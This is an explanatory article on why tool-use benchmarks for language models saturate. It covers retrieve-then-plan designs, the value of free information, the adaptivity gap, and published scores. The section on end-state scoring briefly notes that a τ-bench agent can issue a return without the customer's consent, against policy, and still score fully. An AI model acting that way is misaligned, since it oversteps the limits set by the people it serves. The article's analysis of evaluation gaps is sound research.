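# Benchmark Saturation in Tool-Use Evaluation: How Retrieve-Then-Plan Designs Can Hide Reasoning Failures

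## Tool-use benchmarks, information-only tools and saturation

A tool-use benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well a large language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) works with outside software, such as a flight search or a shop's order database. Each task consists of a request, some tools and a scoring rule. Researchers and developers use the scores to compare models. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones.

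A benchmark can saturate because models have mastered the skill it was designed to measure, or because its tasks can be solved without that skill. In tool use, the skill is often reasoning between calls, which means using one tool's output to decide whether to make another call, which tool to call and what inputs to give it. If a model can collect every fact first and reason only afterwards, it can score well without reasoning between calls.

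### How a tool call works

A language model produces text and nothing else, so it cannot look up a fare by itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". It asks, and a program around it does the work. The exchange runs in a loop:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each available tool: its name, what it does and which inputs it accepts.
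2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs.
3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as text.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model, which takes its next turn. The loop normally ends when the model gives an answer instead of another call.

The tool descriptions are short. In *TREK* (2026), a trip-planning benchmark, the tool "search_flights" has the description "Search for flights between two cities." Its inputs include a departure city, an arrival city and a choice between a one-way and a round trip.

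Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that, by default, the model chooses on every turn whether to call a tool or answer. One turn can contain several calls, but they cannot depend on each other's results because the model writes them all before seeing any results. Using one call's result to decide on the next therefore takes at least two rounds of tool calls.

Alternating thought and action in language models goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which used a few worked examples to prompt Google's PaLM-540B to write a thought, take an action, read the result and think again. Current models usually call tools in a built-in structured format instead of ReAct's plain text, but they can still think before each call.

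### How benchmarks score tool use

The simplest method compares the model's call with the call the designers expected. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calling, does this for many of its tasks. Its checker, described in *Notation Matters* (2026), parses the call into its grammatical parts and compares them with a reference. This suits tasks with one right call, and models are now very good at them. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, while long-horizon reasoning remained an open problem. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) notes that a model can score near the maximum on the leaderboard's simpler categories and still fail the multi-turn ones.

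Matching tool calls becomes awkward for longer tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that requiring particular calls in a particular order is too rigid, since models regularly find valid routes that the designers did not anticipate. In most cases, it recommends grading what the model produced rather than the route it took.

When a task's output is an answer, the benchmark scores that answer. According to *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026), MCP-Atlas, whose tasks typically take three to six tool calls, compares the final response with a list of claims and allows partial credit. Other benchmarks check the answer with code. In *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models write a minute-by-minute travel itinerary, which is converted into a fixed format. Code then tests whether the route is consistent, the attractions are open and the costs add up.

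When the task is to change something, the scorer can inspect the environment. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a model reports that it has booked a flight, but it succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to customer service. In one task, a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but if only one option is possible, will accept whichever saves more money. The model passes if the final database shows the right return and no other changes, and if its messages to the customer contain the two correct sums, 54.04 and 41.64. It may look up any information along the way.

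*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) points out that scoring only the end of a task accepts many different trajectories, or full records of a model's reasoning, calls and results on that task. This is fair to models that find an unexpected route, but the score does not show how a model got there, including how it reasoned between calls. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that in their own benchmark a model can issue a return without the customer's explicit consent, in breach of the shop's policy, and still receive full marks.

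### Information-only and state-changing tools

An information-only tool returns facts without changing the environment, while a state-changing tool alters it, for example by booking a room, deleting a file or making a payment. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only. Software that follows the standard may then let the model use the tool without asking a person to confirm. The label is only a hint (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026), because a careless or malicious developer can mislabel a tool. The standard assumes that an unlabeled tool can change the environment.

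Many benchmarks mix information-only tools with tools that change data. The retail part of τ-bench, for example, has seven tools that write to the database and eight that do not. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang et al., 2024), in contrast, gives the model six tools for searching a fixed collection of nearly four million records on flights, distances, restaurants and the like. The model can also record what it finds in a notebook, but it cannot alter the travel data.

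The order of lookups in a fixed database doesn't affect their results. A hotel's price is the same whether the model looks it up before or after the flight, and an unnecessary lookup only wastes time and money. Mistakes with state-changing tools are harder to correct. In τ-bench's shop, a customer can modify or cancel a pending order only once, so a model that acts before it has the whole request may be unable to complete the rest.

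### A trip with nine lookups

Suppose a traveller in Vienna wants to spend two nights in Lisbon, Naples or Porto on fixed dates. There is one hotel to consider in each city, and the traveller wants the cheapest trip with a hotel at no more than €110 a night. The model has one tool that returns the fare between two cities on a given date and another that returns a hotel's nightly price. Finding the answer requires six fares (out and back for each city) and three hotel prices.

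| City | Flight out | Flight back | Hotel per night | Total for two nights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | €95 | €110 | €90 | €385 |
| Naples | €60 | €70 | €120 | €370 |
| Porto | €130 | €90 | €80 | €380 |

The request already includes the cities and dates, so the model can write all nine calls before it has any prices. It sends them in one turn and receives nine numbers. It adds up three totals, rules out Naples because the hotel is too expensive, and gives Porto as the cheapest valid trip at €380.

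This is a retrieve-then-plan design, in which a model can solve the task by first collecting all the facts it needs with tools and then working out the answer. The residual problem is what remains to be solved once the model has those facts. Here, it is a little arithmetic and one comparison with a price limit, which the model could do just as well if the request had included the nine prices.

A model could make fewer calls on this task by reasoning between them. It could look up the three hotel prices first, rule out Naples, and then look up only the four fares that still matter, for a total of seven calls instead of nine. But a scorer that checks only the final answer would give both approaches the same mark.

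Not every task with information-only tools can be separated so easily into retrieval and then planning. If the request were for a hotel in whichever city has the cheapest flight, the model would need the fares to determine which hotel price to look up, unless it looked up the hotel prices for every city. That would be easy for three cities but might not be for three thousand.

Even when a task can be split into retrieval and then planning, the planning can be hard. In DeepPlanning's travel tasks, the model looks up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then has to fit them into an itinerary in which a small change to one item can upset the timing or budget of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues tested leading models in January 2026, the best produced a fully correct itinerary in only 35% of cases, so the benchmark was not saturated even though its tools only provide information.

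*COMPASS* (2025) makes a similar distinction between using the tools and solving the task. One of its simulated users wants the cheapest combination of flight and hotel for a five-day trip from New York to Yellowstone, on a budget of $2,200. The strongest models made errors in fewer than 1% of their tool calls, but this did not guarantee success, because they still had to choose which searches to run and combine the results into a plan.

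One way to find out how much of a task's difficulty remains once the facts are gathered is to give the model those facts and remove its tools. TravelPlanner has a mode that does this, which Xie and colleagues call sole-planning, and a full mode in which the model has to search for the facts itself. If a model does about as well in both, searching adds little to the difficulty. A gap between them is harder to interpret, because the model might have failed to reason between tool calls or might only have entered an input incorrectly.

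### Another meaning of "retrieve then plan"

In research on tools, "retrieve then plan" can also mean that the system retrieves descriptions of tools. A company may have thousands of tools, too many to describe to the model at once, so the system has to find the relevant ones before the model can plan.

*Plan or Retrieve First?* (Zhang, Surana and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding tools in a catalogue of 46,984. "Retrieve-then-Plan" searches the catalogue for descriptions that resemble the user's request and passes the best matches to the model. "Plan-then-Retrieve" has the model describe hypothetical tools that would help with the request, then searches for real ones that resemble them. Retrieve-then-Plan worked better for requests that needed a single tool, and Plan-then-Retrieve worked better for requests that needed several from the same category.

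The experiment never ran the tools, so they returned no facts for a model to reason about. In the Vienna example, this kind of retrieval would mean finding the fare tool in a catalogue, and it would end before the model looked up any prices. A benchmark can make that search very hard and still have a trivial residual problem. From here on, "retrieve-then-plan" refers only to designs in which a model can gather the facts before it plans.

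### When a benchmark is saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. A high score by one model is therefore not enough. If the top models are indistinguishable but score well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation. For example, if the top five models are all stuck at 35%, a better model could still clearly outscore them.

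To measure how tightly the leaders are bunched, Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the uncertainty in that gap. For a benchmark of n tasks, with scores written as fractions, they calculate:

- SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]
- R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
- saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE estimates how far the gap might move by chance. The formula deliberately divides by √n where a textbook standard error would divide by n, to stop very large benchmarks from looking more discriminating than they are. The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a best score of 99% and a fifth-best of 97% give an index of about 0.90, which falls in the highest band. If the fifth-best score were 80%, the index would be about 0.12. The index measures only how close the top scores are, so it can also be high for a stagnated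 benchmark, and a reader has to look at the scores themselves to tell saturation from stagnation.

Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study showed saturation. According to the study, this is not always bad, because if a benchmark is a valid test of a skill, saturation means that models have the skill and the task is solved. For the Vienna trip, the skill would be looking up nine prices and finding the cheapest valid total. A model that always succeeds can do that, but its success doesn't show whether it can do more. Weak models may also succeed, and the benchmark would then fail to separate them from strong models, even if the strong models were far better at using one result to choose the next call.

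Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) argue in *ZebraArena* that many existing benchmarks emphasise factual retrieval, and that the reasoning becomes shallow once the model has the relevant information. A model could get a perfect score on such a benchmark with excellent reasoning between calls or with none, so a near-perfect score does not show that it can reason while using tools.

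## Theory: when gathering information can be separated from planning

For the Vienna trip, a model can collect all nine prices before it thinks about any of them, and its answer will be no worse. The same holds for any task that meets four conditions:

- The calls change nothing in the environment.
- Calls are free, or the limit on them leaves room for every lookup that could matter. A scoring rule that deducts marks for extra calls makes them costly even if the tools themselves cost nothing.
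- From the request alone, the model can list the useful calls or write a script that will make them.
- All the results fit in the model's context, which is the text it can take into account at once.

A model that reasons between calls on such a task ends up with some of the available facts. A model that collects everything first has those facts and some extra ones, which it can ignore and give the same answer. If the benchmark scores only the answer, the best possible score from collecting first is therefore at least as high as the best possible score from reasoning between calls.

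### The value of free information

Decision theory has a more general form of this argument, known as Good's theorem after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. The theorem states that an agent who wants the highest expected payoff never does worse, on average, by making a free observation before choosing. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

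The proof compares two sums. Let f(j, k) be the probability that the observation has result k, multiplied by the expected payoff of answer j given that result.

- Without looking, the agent must choose one answer for all results, so it can expect at most max_j Σ_k f(j, k).
- After looking, it can choose the best answer for each result, so it can expect Σ_k max_j f(j, k).

The second amount can't be smaller, because the best answer for each result is at least as good for that result as any single answer chosen in advance.

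For example, suppose one airline charges €100 for a flight, and another charges €80 with probability 0.6 or €130 with probability 0.4. If a user asks for the cheaper airline, a model that doesn't look up the second airline's fare should name that airline, and it will be right 60% of the time. Looking up the fare raises this to 100%. If the second airline's possible fares were €80 and €90, looking would make no difference, because that airline would always be cheaper.

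The theorem's assumptions resemble the conditions for gathering information before planning. Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now* that "free" rules out costs in money, time and missed opportunities. The observation also must not affect anything that the choice's success depends on. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. A hotel search that put a temporary hold on the last room would break this assumption in much the same way.

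The theorem assumes an observation that the agent already knows it can make. It doesn't cover how to find useful observations, so a retrieve-then-plan design also needs calls that the model can list or script in advance.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even when looking is free. In one of their cases, an agent glances at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions, and can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours the wrong answer about whether the number is odd or even. The same happens at every position, so an agent who plans to bet on odd or even would do better not to look. The case depends on the agent not knowing exactly what it has observed. This is less of a concern with tools, because the model receives their results as text it can reread.

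### When extra facts hurt

Good's theorem also assumes that the agent will use what it learns well. Skyrms gives the counterexample of a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusions from the evidence and then picks the worst option. Language models can violate the assumption in a milder way, because surplus text can make their answers worse.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Blank space in place of the irrelevant text also lowered accuracy, although the effect varied widely. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points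 on school mathematics problems and none on a task of adding three numbers from a list, while Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions.

Distracting text that looks relevant can do more harm than obvious filler. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports how accurately Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small model, answered factual questions as the share of these "hard distractors" in its input rose. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, accuracy was 87.0% with no hard distractors, 72.5% when they made up a tenth of the distracting text and 62.0% when they made up all of it. More than half of the loss came from the first tenth. With inputs of 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 82.5% over the full range.

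Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar pattern on tool-use tasks. On the retail part of τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 74.8 to 70.4 when they added an unrelated document, and to 25.2 when they added unhelpful text written to resemble the task. They also gave several models tools, including a retriever and a calculator, for a range of problems. The tools improved results on clean input and worsened them on input with distractors.

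These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive. They still suggest that collecting everything is safest when there isn't much to collect. Nine prices take up a few lines, but if a full collection runs to thousands of records, a model may do better by choosing its calls carefully, even if extra calls carry no penalty. It could also collect everything and then pick out the relevant facts, which takes some reasoning after the calls but none between them. When Du and colleagues told GPT-4o to copy out the relevant facts before solving a problem, its score on a test of long inputs improved by up to 4%.

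The condition that all results fit in the context is also stricter than it looks, because the software around a model may shorten results even when there is plenty of room. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, count a strategy as feasible only if the prompt, the model's own text and all tool inputs and outputs fit within a token budget. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux activity. Over 720 runs, the agent's largest prompt filled only 5.75% of the context, yet the software shortened 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before they reached the model. Whether this caused the agent's wrong diagnoses is unknown. A model could ask for the missing part, but according to research cited in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents rarely request the rest of an over-long response.

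### Why saturation also needs an easy residual problem

Even if a task meets all four conditions, it can still be hard, as DeepPlanning's itineraries are. ZebraArena is another hard benchmark whose tools only provide information. For scores to approach 100%, the residual problem has to be easy as well. A simple formula separates the two parts:

accuracy = G × P

G is the probability that the model gathers all the facts it needs, and P is the probability that it gives the right answer once it has them. The formula assumes that a model with a missing fact always gets the answer wrong, though in practice lucky guesses would add a little to the score.

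Suppose a model makes the nine calls for the Vienna trip, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right. Then G = 0.999⁹ ≈ 0.991. If P is 0.99, the accuracy is 0.991 × 0.99 ≈ 0.981.

A weaker model that gets 99% of its calls right would have a G of 0.914. But a faulty call often returns an error message, and the model can try again without penalty. If it notices every failure and retries once with the same 99% chance of success, the chance of missing a given fact falls to 0.01%, and G rises to 0.999. Retries without penalty can therefore bring G close to 1 for both weak and strong models. If P is also close to 1 for both, the benchmark is saturated.

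An easy residual problem hides poor reasoning between calls. On the Vienna trip, a model that doesn't reason between calls can still score 98%, so even excellent reasoning there can add at most two points.

When the residual problem is hard, readers can't tell from the score why a model fails. If P were 0.35 instead of 0.99, the model in the first calculation would score about 34.7%. A reader might conclude that it is bad at using tools, although it gathers all the facts 99% of the time and perfect tool use would add only 0.3 points. A model with the opposite weakness could score about 35% if it got each call right only 89.1% of the time, never retried and had a P of 0.99.

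To tell these two models apart, a benchmark has to measure G or P separately. TravelPlanner's sole-planning mode estimates P by giving the model the facts. This estimate may be too high for the full task, because a model that does its own searching also collects irrelevant results, which can lower P.

### Data dependence and decision dependence

Unlike the Vienna trip, some tasks need the result of one call as input to the next. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The model can't look up the parent company's employee count until it has found out which company owns Instagram.

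It can still plan the whole sequence in advance. Otani and colleagues told models to write "$i" for the output of step i, counting from zero. In that notation, a simplified plan for the question is:

- Step 0: look up the number of employees at Google.
- Step 1: look up the parent company of Instagram.
- Step 2: look up the number of employees at $1.
- Step 3: compare $0 with $2.

This is data dependence, in which a later call needs a value from an earlier one, but the model can write the sequence in advance with a placeholder for that value. An ordinary program can then run the plan and fill in the value. Even in a chain of twenty such lookups, the model would have nothing to decide between calls. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a task requires between them.

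In full-horizon planning, the model writes the whole sequence of calls before making any of them. In step-by-step planning, it chooses one call at a time after seeing the previous result. Otani and colleagues compared the two on questions of this kind and found that full-horizon planning was about as accurate, provided the model could make a new plan after a failed call.

A simple chain can require some reasoning when a call fails. For example, a lookup of "employees" may fail because the field is named "employee_counts" and the tool doesn't accept approximate names. The model then has to read the error message and correct the call.

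In decision dependence, an earlier result determines which call should come next. Suppose a user asks why a delivery is late. If the tracking tool shows that the goods are at customs, the model should look up the customs form. If they are with the courier, it should look up the driver's route. A placeholder for a single value can't represent this choice.

But the model could avoid the choice by looking up both the form and the route. This takes far more calls as the possibilities multiply. If each result points to one of ten possible next calls, a model that reads each result can follow a chain of four steps with four calls. It would need 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 calls to be sure of covering the same chain without reading anything. Even that would work if the model had unlimited calls and enough room for the results. Decision dependence therefore forces a model to reason between calls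 only if something stops it from trying every branch, such as a limit on calls or a set of options too large to list.

### A parcel and eight possible days

A small example shows how much the limit on calls matters. A parcel arrived on one of eight days, numbered 1 to 8, each equally likely. The model must name the day of arrival. It has one information-only tool, which takes a day k and returns "yes" if the parcel had arrived by the end of that day and "no" otherwise.

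If the model chooses each question after seeing the last answer, it can halve the possibilities every time. Suppose the parcel arrived on day 6:

1. The model asks about day 4, and the answer is "no". Days 5 to 8 remain.
2. It asks about day 6, and the answer is "yes". Days 5 and 6 remain.
3. It asks about day 5, and the answer is "no". The parcel arrived on day 6.

Three questions are enough whatever the day, because three yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities.

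If the model has to choose all its questions in advance, it needs seven to be certain, one for each day from 1 to 7. Without the question about day 3, for example, it couldn't tell an arrival on day 3 from one on day 4, since every other question has the same answer in both cases. It doesn't need to ask about day 8, because the answer is always "yes".

With only three fixed questions, the model has at most a 50% chance of naming the right day. Questions about days 2, 4 and 6 sort the eight days into four pairs, and the model has to guess within a pair. Other choices of three days still give only four groups, though the groups differ in size. The model can name only one day from each group, so it will be right for four of the eight days.

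The same reasoning gives the best possible chance of a correct answer for any number of calls:

| Calls allowed | Each question chosen after the last answer | All questions fixed in advance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 37.5% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 100% | 62.5% | 1.60 |
| 5 | 100% | 75% | 1.33 |
| 6 | 100% | 87.5% | 1.14 |
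| 7 or more | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

With seven or more calls, both methods score 100%, so a benchmark built from such tasks could not distinguish a model that reasons between calls from one that asks everything at once. With a limit of three calls and the same tool, question and answer, the model that reasons between calls could still score 100%, while the other could score only 50% on average. A limit of one call would be too strict, because no model would have an earlier answer to use.

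A penalty for each call can have a similar effect. If the benchmark deducted 5 points per call from a maximum of 100, a model that chose its questions one at a time could score 85. The best fixed plan would still be to ask all seven questions, for an average score of 65.

The example also shows how the value of a question depends on earlier answers. Once an answer shows that the parcel had not arrived by day 4, asking about day 2 adds no information. Good's theorem guarantees only that a free question does no harm on average, so a model with free questions doesn't need to work out which ones are useful. It does need to work this out if questions are limited or not free.

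### The adaptivity gap

In optimisation, a plan is adaptive if its later steps can respond to what earlier steps reveal. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, proposed the "adaptivity gap" to measure how much this helps. The gap is the largest ratio, across all instances of a problem, of the best adaptive plan's expected value to the best fixed plan's expected value. The ratio can't be below 1, because a fixed plan is an adaptive plan that ignores what it learns.

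Their problem concerns a knapsack with a capacity of 1 and items whose sizes are uncertain until someone puts them in. In one instance, three items are worth 1 each:

- Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6, with equal probability.
- Item 2 has size 0.8.
- Item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability.

The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3. Item 2 fits after item 1 only if item 1 turns out to be small, so the expected value is 1.5. An adaptive plan also starts with item 1, but switches to item 3 if item 1 is large. This gives a second chance of fitting two items and raises the expected value to 1.75. The ratio for this instance is 1.75 / 1.5 = 7/6.

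*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) defines the gap for one objective and one set of probabilities, with a limit of k steps. This definition applies to the parcel example, and the last column of the table gives the gap for each number of calls. The gap is 2 with three calls and disappears with seven.

The gap between adaptive and fixed plans can be much larger for longer searches. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) analyses a general form of the parcel problem, with n yes-or-no questions and n + 1 equally likely answers. The number of questions an adaptive plan needs grows only with the logarithm of n. For a fixed list, the expected number grows in proportion to n, even if the questioner can stop as soon as the answer is certain. With 1,024 possible days, halving the remaining days with each question takes 10 questions, while a fixed set that guarantees the answer needs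 1,023.

For other problems, fixed plans lose much less. Dean and colleagues proved that the gap for their knapsack problem is at most 4. For a class of problems with diminishing returns, *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) puts the gap at e/(e − 1), about 1.58, so the best fixed plan always achieves at least 63% of the best adaptive plan's value. On a benchmark made of such problems, reasoning between calls might improve scores only modestly, even with a tight limit on calls.

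Checking the results a few times can also provide much of the benefit. In *Stochastic Knapsack*, Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) study plans that can check the state of the knapsack only a limited number of times. As an example of queries that cost money and time, they cite language model prompts and the tool calls these trigger. In a version of the problem where overfilling the knapsack forfeits everything, they prove that a single check can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1.69. In the parcel example, a model that checks its results only once before finishing its questions needs four calls. It asks about day 4, checks the answer, then asks all three remaining questions about the correct half. This takes three fewer calls than the fixed plan, and a second check saves only one more.

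A large gap doesn't guarantee that the model has to reason between calls, because it may be able to write the whole adaptive plan in advance. A short program could carry out the halving rule for the parcel without the model reading any answers until the end. Even a plan with many branches may come from a simple rule. Dean and colleagues describe a knapsack problem with two types of item, in which the full decision tree for 20 items has at least 184,756 endpoints. Yet the best plan is to use one type when the remaining capacity is odd and the other when it is even, as long as both are available. A model would have more trouble scripting its response to results it couldn't foresee, such as a note in a customer's record that changes what it should look up next.

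## Score data: what near-perfect results show and what they cannot

If a task meets the four conditions for separating retrieval from planning, and its residual problem is easy, weak and strong models should both score close to 100%. Published scores do cluster near the top on very simple tool-use tasks, but they usually spread out on longer tasks, even when the tools only provide information.

### AgentFloor's six tiers

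*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) uses 30 tasks in six tiers to test where small models can replace large ones. All the tasks share eight tools and a small database. Seven of the tools search, look up, compare or calculate, and the eighth submits the final decision. The study compared GPT-5 with 16 open-weight models over 16,542 scored runs.

| Tier | What the task requires | Steps allowed | Best open-weight model | GPT-5 |
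|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100% (Gemma 4 26B) | 80% |
| A | One tool call | 2 | 96% (three models) | 98% |
| B | Two calls, with the first result feeding the second | 4 | 84% (Ministral 3 8B, Qwen3 14B) | 82% |
| C | Choosing what to do next from a result | 6 | 59% (Gemma 4 26B) | 51% |
| D | Combining sources that may conflict | 8 | 36% (Nemotron 3 Nano 4B) | 42% |
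| E | A long plan under lasting constraints | 10 | 16% (Ministral 3 8B) | 10% |

Small models match GPT-5 on tier A, the simplest tasks. One of the three models that reached 96% there has only about 4 billion parameters. Over the whole benchmark, Gemma 4 26B passed 60.0% of matched runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%, which met the study's preset standard for equivalence. The two were also equivalent on tier A, but there were too few runs to tell whether they were equivalent on tiers B, C and D. GPT-5 was better on tier E, where Gemma 4 26B never succeeded.

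Across all the models, the steepest drop is between tier B, which has only data dependence, and tier C, which has decision dependence. Qwen3 14B fell from 84% to 16%. The drop is consistent with reasoning between calls being the hard part, but each tier has only five tasks, so something else about the tier C tasks could be responsible.

Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. To pass, a run must follow a required sequence of tools and reach the right answer. On one tier E task, Ministral 3 8B made the right calls but gave its answer as text instead of submitting it. An explicit instruction to submit raised its passes from none of five runs to all five. Doubling the number of steps raised GPT-5's passes on the same task from one of nine runs to four. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models may do better on the upper tiers.

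Even tier A isn't saturated for models in general. Only five of the 16 open-weight models scored above 90% on it, and Ministral 3 14B scored just 24%, although the 8B version scored 84%.

### Single-turn and multi-turn scores on the Berkeley leaderboard

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard's basic single-turn tasks require one or more function calls. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) points out that no call in these tasks uses another's output. The tasks therefore test whether a model can choose a function and fill in its inputs, but not whether it can reason from one call's result to the next call.

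*Agent-Reflex* reports these percentage scores for the fourth version of the leaderboard. Patil and colleagues took some functions from experts and others from users, and the table lists the two groups separately.

| Model | Single-turn, expert-curated | Single-turn, user-contributed | Multi-turn | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 80.9 | 35.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 48.5 | 75.5 |
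| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 61.4 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 83.1 | 60.8 | 80.0 |

On the expert-curated single-turn tasks, the small Qwen3-8B scores within a point of Gemini 3 Pro and ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It trails Gemini by 25 points on multi-turn tasks and by 73 on web search. Web search only returns information, so models' scores can differ widely on tasks with information-only tools.

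Single-turn scores are not uniformly high either. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports results for a range of open models on the leaderboard's third version. They scored between 78.8% and 94.3% on the simplest calls, and between 47.3% and 78.6% when they had to choose among several user-contributed functions.

Newer models haven't saturated the multi-turn tasks. In *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tested models on the leaderboard's four multi-turn categories, which have 200 conversations each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 64.9%, Claude Haiku 5.5 49.1% and Qwen3-8B 41.4%. Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained specifically for tool calling, had the highest average at 70.1%.

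It would be wrong to put the whole gap between single-turn and multi-turn scores down to reasoning between calls, because the multi-turn tasks differ in other ways:

- They use state-changing tools. In the basic category, 610 of the 1,142 calls in the reference solutions change something.
- Some conversations withhold a function or an input that the model needs.
- The simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so a model that asks permission before deleting a file fails that turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who could answer, Haiku's average rose by 4.4 points.
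- The software that reads a model's output can affect its score. Phi-4-mini scored zero because this software found no valid tool calls in its replies.

The multi-turn scorer also does not penalize models for collecting surplus information. The reference solutions for the basic category contain 532 read-only calls. Sonnet 5.5 made 459 more than these solutions required, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 67 more.

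### How general the pattern is

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) comes closest to being a suite on which every model scores near 100%. Each task needs a single call to one of 16 simple tools, such as a unit converter, an air-quality lookup or a policy search. Seven models averaged 97.9% under normal conditions. Three scored 100%, and the lowest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 92.7%.

When the researchers removed or corrupted parts of the tools' output, the models' average score fell to 45.5%, and no model reached 60%. A perfect score was impossible because some of the damaged output no longer contained enough information to recover the answer. But the drop still shows how much the near-perfect scores depended on intact tool output. Zheng and colleagues do not call tool use saturated.

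Other suites show the same mixture:

- In the scores that *Agent-Reflex* reports for ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-235B all reach 100% on multi-step tasks. Their multi-turn scores are 70%, 50% and 63.3%.
- In *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), which tests tools for robots and other embodied systems, most models score between 0.94 and 0.96 for filling in tool inputs. The best overall success rate in using the tools is 0.70.
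- *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older small model, chose the right tool 98.4% of the time from a list of 10. Its accuracy fell by 10.2 points when the list grew to 100.

Models can score highly even on tasks with state-changing tools. *Agent-Reflex* reports 98% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the telecom part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Qwen3-8B scores 18%, so the tasks still separate weak models from strong ones.

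Weak and strong models therefore both get near-perfect scores much less often than a general claim about information-only tools would imply. They do so mainly on single calls with clear requests and clean results. Little score data shows the same pattern on longer retrieve-then-plan tasks like the Vienna trip, and the argument for it there is mostly theoretical.

### How much a near-perfect score proves

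Suppose a model solves 198 of 200 tasks, or 99%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of success rates compatible with that result, using a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The usual textbook formula is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

With p = 0.99 and n = 200, it gives 97.6% to 100.4%, which is impossible at the upper end. The Wilson interval behaves better near the limits. With z = 1.96, it is

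[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a success rate of 96.4% to 99.7%, so the model might fail once in 28 tasks or once in about 360. That difference would matter a lot to a company running thousands of tasks a day.

A perfect score leaves uncertainty too. If a model's true failure rate is f, its chance of solving n independent tasks in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

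f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tasks solved without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 48 | 6.1% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Repeating the same tasks adds less evidence than running new ones. Each clean score in ToolRobustBench comes from 192 runs, made up of four rounds of the same 48 tasks. A perfect score would put the failure rate below 1.5% if the runs were independent tasks, but only below 6.1% if each task counts once. In AgentFloor, all nine of GPT-5's failures on tier A0 came from one task, a summary whose wording didn't match the checker's keywords.

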